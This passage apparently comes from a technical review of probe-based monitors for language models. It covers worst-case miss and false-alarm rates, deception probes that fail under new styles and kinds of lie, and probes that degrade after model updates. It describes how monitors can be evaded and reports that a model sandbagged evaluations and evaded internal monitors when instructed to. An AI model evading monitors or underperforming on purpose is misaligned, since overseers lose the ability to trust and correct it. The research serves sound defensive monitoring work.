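The next table gives the highest miss rate over the five attack sets and the highest false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts, short or long.

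| Monitor | Weighted error | Highest miss rate | Highest false-alarm rate, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 20.65%, red-team | 0.7% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 35.50%, red-team | 1.17% |
| Window-trained probe, used with hard maxima | 2.50% | 22.97%, red-team | 1.85% |
| Design found by automated search | 2.53% | 32.05%, multi-turn | 1.72% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 42.46%, red-team | 1.23% |
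| Attention | 3.53% | 87.88%, long | 0.3% |
| Attention-trained probe, used with hard maxima | 21.93% | 8.35%, short | 43.97% |

The selected probe and the window-trained probe with hard maxima have almost the same weighted error, but one's highest miss rate is nearly twice the other's. Kramár and colleagues preferred the selected probe because the other's results varied much more between training runs. The probe in the last row missed at most 8.35% of any attack set but flagged 43.97% of ordinary long prompts, so a report needs to include the worst value of each error rate.

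A worst-case score can also guide the design of a monitor. In their automated search, Kramár and colleagues scored each candidate design by the largest of several weighted error rates instead of the average. A miss rate of 25% on short attacks counted as much as a false-alarm rate of 0.5% on ordinary short prompts. The search used some long prompts to score the candidates, so the winning design's low miss rate on long attacks (4.76%) is weaker evidence of how it would perform under shifts that nobody foresaw.

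### Averaging tokens or taking the maximum

The mean probe fails on long prompts because a short harmful request hardly changes an average over so many tokens. If the request takes up 90 of 900,000 tokens, it has 0.01% of the weight in the average. Learned weights reduce this problem but don't remove it. Suppose the attention probe gives each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one. The request then has 99% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 9% in a prompt of 900,000.

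A hard maximum has the opposite weakness, because a longer harmless prompt has more chances to contain a token that looks dangerous. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an alarm, the false-alarm rate would be 0.1% for prompts of 1,000 tokens and 59% for prompts of 900,000. The hard-maximum probe with 20 heads missed no long attacks but flagged 82.14% of ordinary long prompts. A version with fewer heads flagged 7.76% of those prompts and missed 0.4% of the attacks, so the error rates also depend on the number of heads.

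Averaging scores over a long prompt has much the same effect as clipping in Huber's test, although Kramár and colleagues don't make this comparison. Clipping limits how far one observation can move the test's result, and averaging gives each token a tiny share of the score. Both prevent a few odd values from causing a false alarm, but they also prevent a few values that reveal a real attack from raising the alarm. Unlike clipping, averaging doesn't cap a single extreme score. A hard maximum removes the protection altogether, because one token can determine the result. The selected probe is a compromise that averages over ten-token windows, which reduces the effect of a single odd token, and then takes the maximum over all windows, so a short passage can still raise the alarm.

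The probe can also pass uncertain prompts to a language model, which is a form of refusal. When the selected probe passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. This method can't help with attacks that the probe confidently scores as harmless, because the probe doesn't pass them on.

### Deception probes in new styles and situations

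Deception probes are meant to detect, from a model's activations, when it is deliberately giving a false answer. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested them on four of Google's Gemma 3 models, with between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters. A system prompt (instructions that precede the user's question) told the model to answer either honestly or falsely, and a linear probe was used to distinguish honest answers from false ones based on the activations at the end of the answer. When the training and test data both consisted of plain factual questions, the AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model.

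Kumar then tested the probes on answers in eight styles, including pirate talk, poetry, slang and sarcasm, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each. The probe on the largest model did no better than guessing. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the mean AUROC on the other four was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so neither mean could include a very low score on any one style. For the largest model, the lowest of the four scores is at least 0.932.

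The probes also failed when the kind of deception changed. The table shows their AUROC on the largest model for factual lies, deception in role-play, and answers in which the model contradicts the belief it otherwise states.

| Training data | Tested on factual lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual lies | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
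| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.147 means that the deceptive answer scored higher than the honest one in only 14.7% of pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.853, but the builders would need labelled examples of the new kind of deception to know to reverse them. Kumar also retrained the probes at the layer that worked best for each new kind, which made the results slightly worse on average.

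Even on factual questions, where their results were near-perfect, the probes may have recognised the instruction to lie rather than the deception itself. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled as deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite that instruction, and the probes distinguished these answers from honest ones just as well as they distinguished actual lies. Kumar acknowledges that the results may not extend to models that deceive without being told to.

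Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also found uneven results. They trained a probe on role-play with Llama 3.1 8B. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

The activations contained the information that the probe needed. Yoo and Skapars trained new probes on labelled examples from each target set, using only the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most. These probes had AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.950. The original probe did badly because it had learned to rely on directions that separated honest from deceptive role-play but did not separate honesty from deception in the target sets.

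Yoo and Skapars then tried to find the useful directions. They gave a language model the training texts with the highest and lowest values along each direction and asked it to judge which directions expressed a contrast that would carry over to other situations. They kept 19 directions and retrained the probe on role-play. Its AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading set, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Choosing the directions with labelled target data gave 0.929 and 0.832. The method without target data achieved 78% of that improvement on the first set and 25% on the second, where the shift was larger.

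*Rift* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It describes each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts, which makes different language models comparable. A detector built on Qwen, a model from Alibaba, recognised deception in two models from other developers, and a deception signal also carried over between languages. When the paper controls for prompt length, transfer between model families is more fragile than transfer between languages.

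### Training with a handful of harmful examples

Builders may have only a few real examples of a rare behaviour but thousands of harmless ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether the harmless examples can make up for the shortage. They trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers. Some probes were trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and others on the same positives with many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). They also tested the spam probes on text messages, a shift from the emails used in training.

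The table shows how the additional negative examples changed the results, averaged over the five best probes. The last column is the change in the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Test data | Positive examples in training | Change in AUROC | Change in miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | −9.3 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | −3.4 points |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | +3.1 points |
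| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | +5.9 points |

The additional examples helped on data like the training data but raised the miss rate under the shift. In the third row, the AUROC improved slightly even though the miss rate rose.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positive examples this way raised the AUROC by 0.026 and lowered the miss rate by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Performance fell with ten or twenty times as many, perhaps because the probes had learned the style of the generated emails, some of which were also very similar to one another.

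The test was easier than a real deployment in one respect. Tyagi and Heimersheim removed emails that the language model misclassified, because they wanted to test whether a probe could find information that the model had. An operator can't filter incoming prompts this way.

A probe trained on ten attacks may work well, but showing that it does requires testing it on more than ten others. If a monitor catches all ten attacks in an independent test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Testing on generated examples can't reduce this uncertainty unless they represent the attacks the monitor will face.

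### A new version of the model is a shift

An update to the language model can shift a probe's inputs even if users send the same prompts. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often this damages a probe. Duan trained probes on two open models to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, private information, and prompts that the model should refuse. Duan then changed the models in up to 12 ways and retested the unchanged probes, which gave 2,520 comparisons across different layers and training samples.

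How often the probes got worse depended strongly on the type of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 0.8% to 3.3% of comparisons, depending on the method. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, did so in 43% to 54% of comparisons and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70. Across all updates, the share of large drops was 57% for the private-information probes but only 8% for the refusal probes.

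A small drop in AUROC can accompany a much larger increase in misses. For the harmful-prompt probes, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, while the median miss rate at 1% false alarms rose by 10 percentage points. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by 0.014 and the median miss rate rose by 11.7 points.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-3B, where standard probes lost about 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC after fine-tuning but showed no comparable drop from quantisation alone.

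Duan repaired damaged probes without new labels. The method runs the same prompts through the old and new models, learns a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the unchanged probe to the mapped activations. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70, and all 111 cases that needed a repair met this standard, which is low for a monitor with a guarantee.

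Shire and Kim tested similar maps at a fixed threshold. With one type of map, the false-alarm rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. Another type failed in 13.

Calculating a new threshold from stored harmless prompts worked much better. In all nine comparisons from the first part of Shire and Kim's study, it brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. To see why, suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution, so that a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean gives 1% false alarms. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the rate becomes about 15%, close to the largest increase they observed. Attack scores rise by the same amount, so the AUROC stays the same, and raising the threshold by 1.3 standard deviations returns the false-alarm rate to 1%.

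Stored harmless prompts can also show whether a new threshold is needed. Shire and Kim estimated the new false-alarm rate from the mean and standard deviation of these prompts' scores under the updated model. This check flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on AUROC flagged only 2% of these large changes.

The builders can't measure the new miss rate with these harmless prompts, so they also need to run their labelled attacks through the updated model. This requires no new labels. If they control the update, they can do this before release instead of waiting for an alarm about a shift.

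Monitors that read text can also get worse when the model changes. Some read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

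OpenAI adds that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower monitorability in OpenAI's standard evaluations. The decline extends "across most output token lengths", according to another passage quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

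The findings about Astra concern monitors of written reasoning and don't show whether activation probes would also do worse. They point to a kind of damage that a new threshold can't repair. A new threshold can correct for a shift that raises all scores by the same amount, because the harmful and harmless cases are still as far apart as before. But if the model stops writing down the evidence, the two kinds of case look more alike to the monitor, and every threshold gives a worse combination of error rates.

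### Choosing the shifts to hold out

A random split between training and test data measures performance only under P. To test the monitor under a shift, the builders have to keep an entire kind of data out of training. For the chatbot monitor, this could be long documents, conversations, one language, the latest month of attacks, or data from a new version of the language model. They can train the monitor without one kind, test it on that kind, and repeat for each of the others. The final monitor can then learn from all the kinds, but its results on them no longer measure how it handles a new kind of data.

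Testing a probe on one split may not be enough, because the results may depend on which split the researcher chooses. There are 70 ways to divide Kumar's eight styles into four for training and four for testing. A probe trained on slang, for example, may do better on sarcasm than one trained on formal prose.

The builders also need to check whether supposedly new examples repeat material from the training data. Kramár and colleagues began with 2,147 long attacks and removed 1,711 whose requests also appeared in the short training data, leaving 436. Otherwise, a probe could have done well on long prompts by recognising requests from its training.

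Data used to choose a monitor can't test it independently. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run with the lowest validation error. Another run often did much better on the test sets, and they suggest that a better mix of validation data might have helped them choose a better run. Choosing by test error would have made the reported errors too low. A team can avoid this bias by developing the monitor on some kinds of shift and reserving others for testing after it has fixed the training data, design and threshold.

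### Reporting the worst result

A useful report gives the miss rate for every attack set and the false-alarm rate for every harmless set, all at the threshold the operator will use. It lists the worst rate of each kind first, with the number of cases. The selected Gemini probe had its worst miss rate on red-team attacks, where it missed 183 of 431. If these attacks are independent draws from a larger population of such attacks, the true miss rate is at most 46.5% with 95% confidence.

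The builders can calculate a 95% limit of this kind for each attack set and report the largest. This is a valid 95% limit on the highest true miss rate, however many sets there are, because it can fail only if the limit for the set with that rate fails. The largest observed rate is less reliable when the sets are small. If a monitor misses 5% of every kind of attack, and the builders test ten kinds with 20 attacks each, there is a 54% chance that at least one kind shows a miss rate of 15% or more. The builders should collect more attacks of that kind before changing the monitor.

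A limit on the miss rate for the worst test set also holds for any mixture of the tested sets, but not for kinds of attack that nobody tested. The attention probe's highest miss rate was 87.88%, but it would have been 43.39% if the test had excluded long attacks. Attackers can search for kinds of attack that the test left out, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the monitor.
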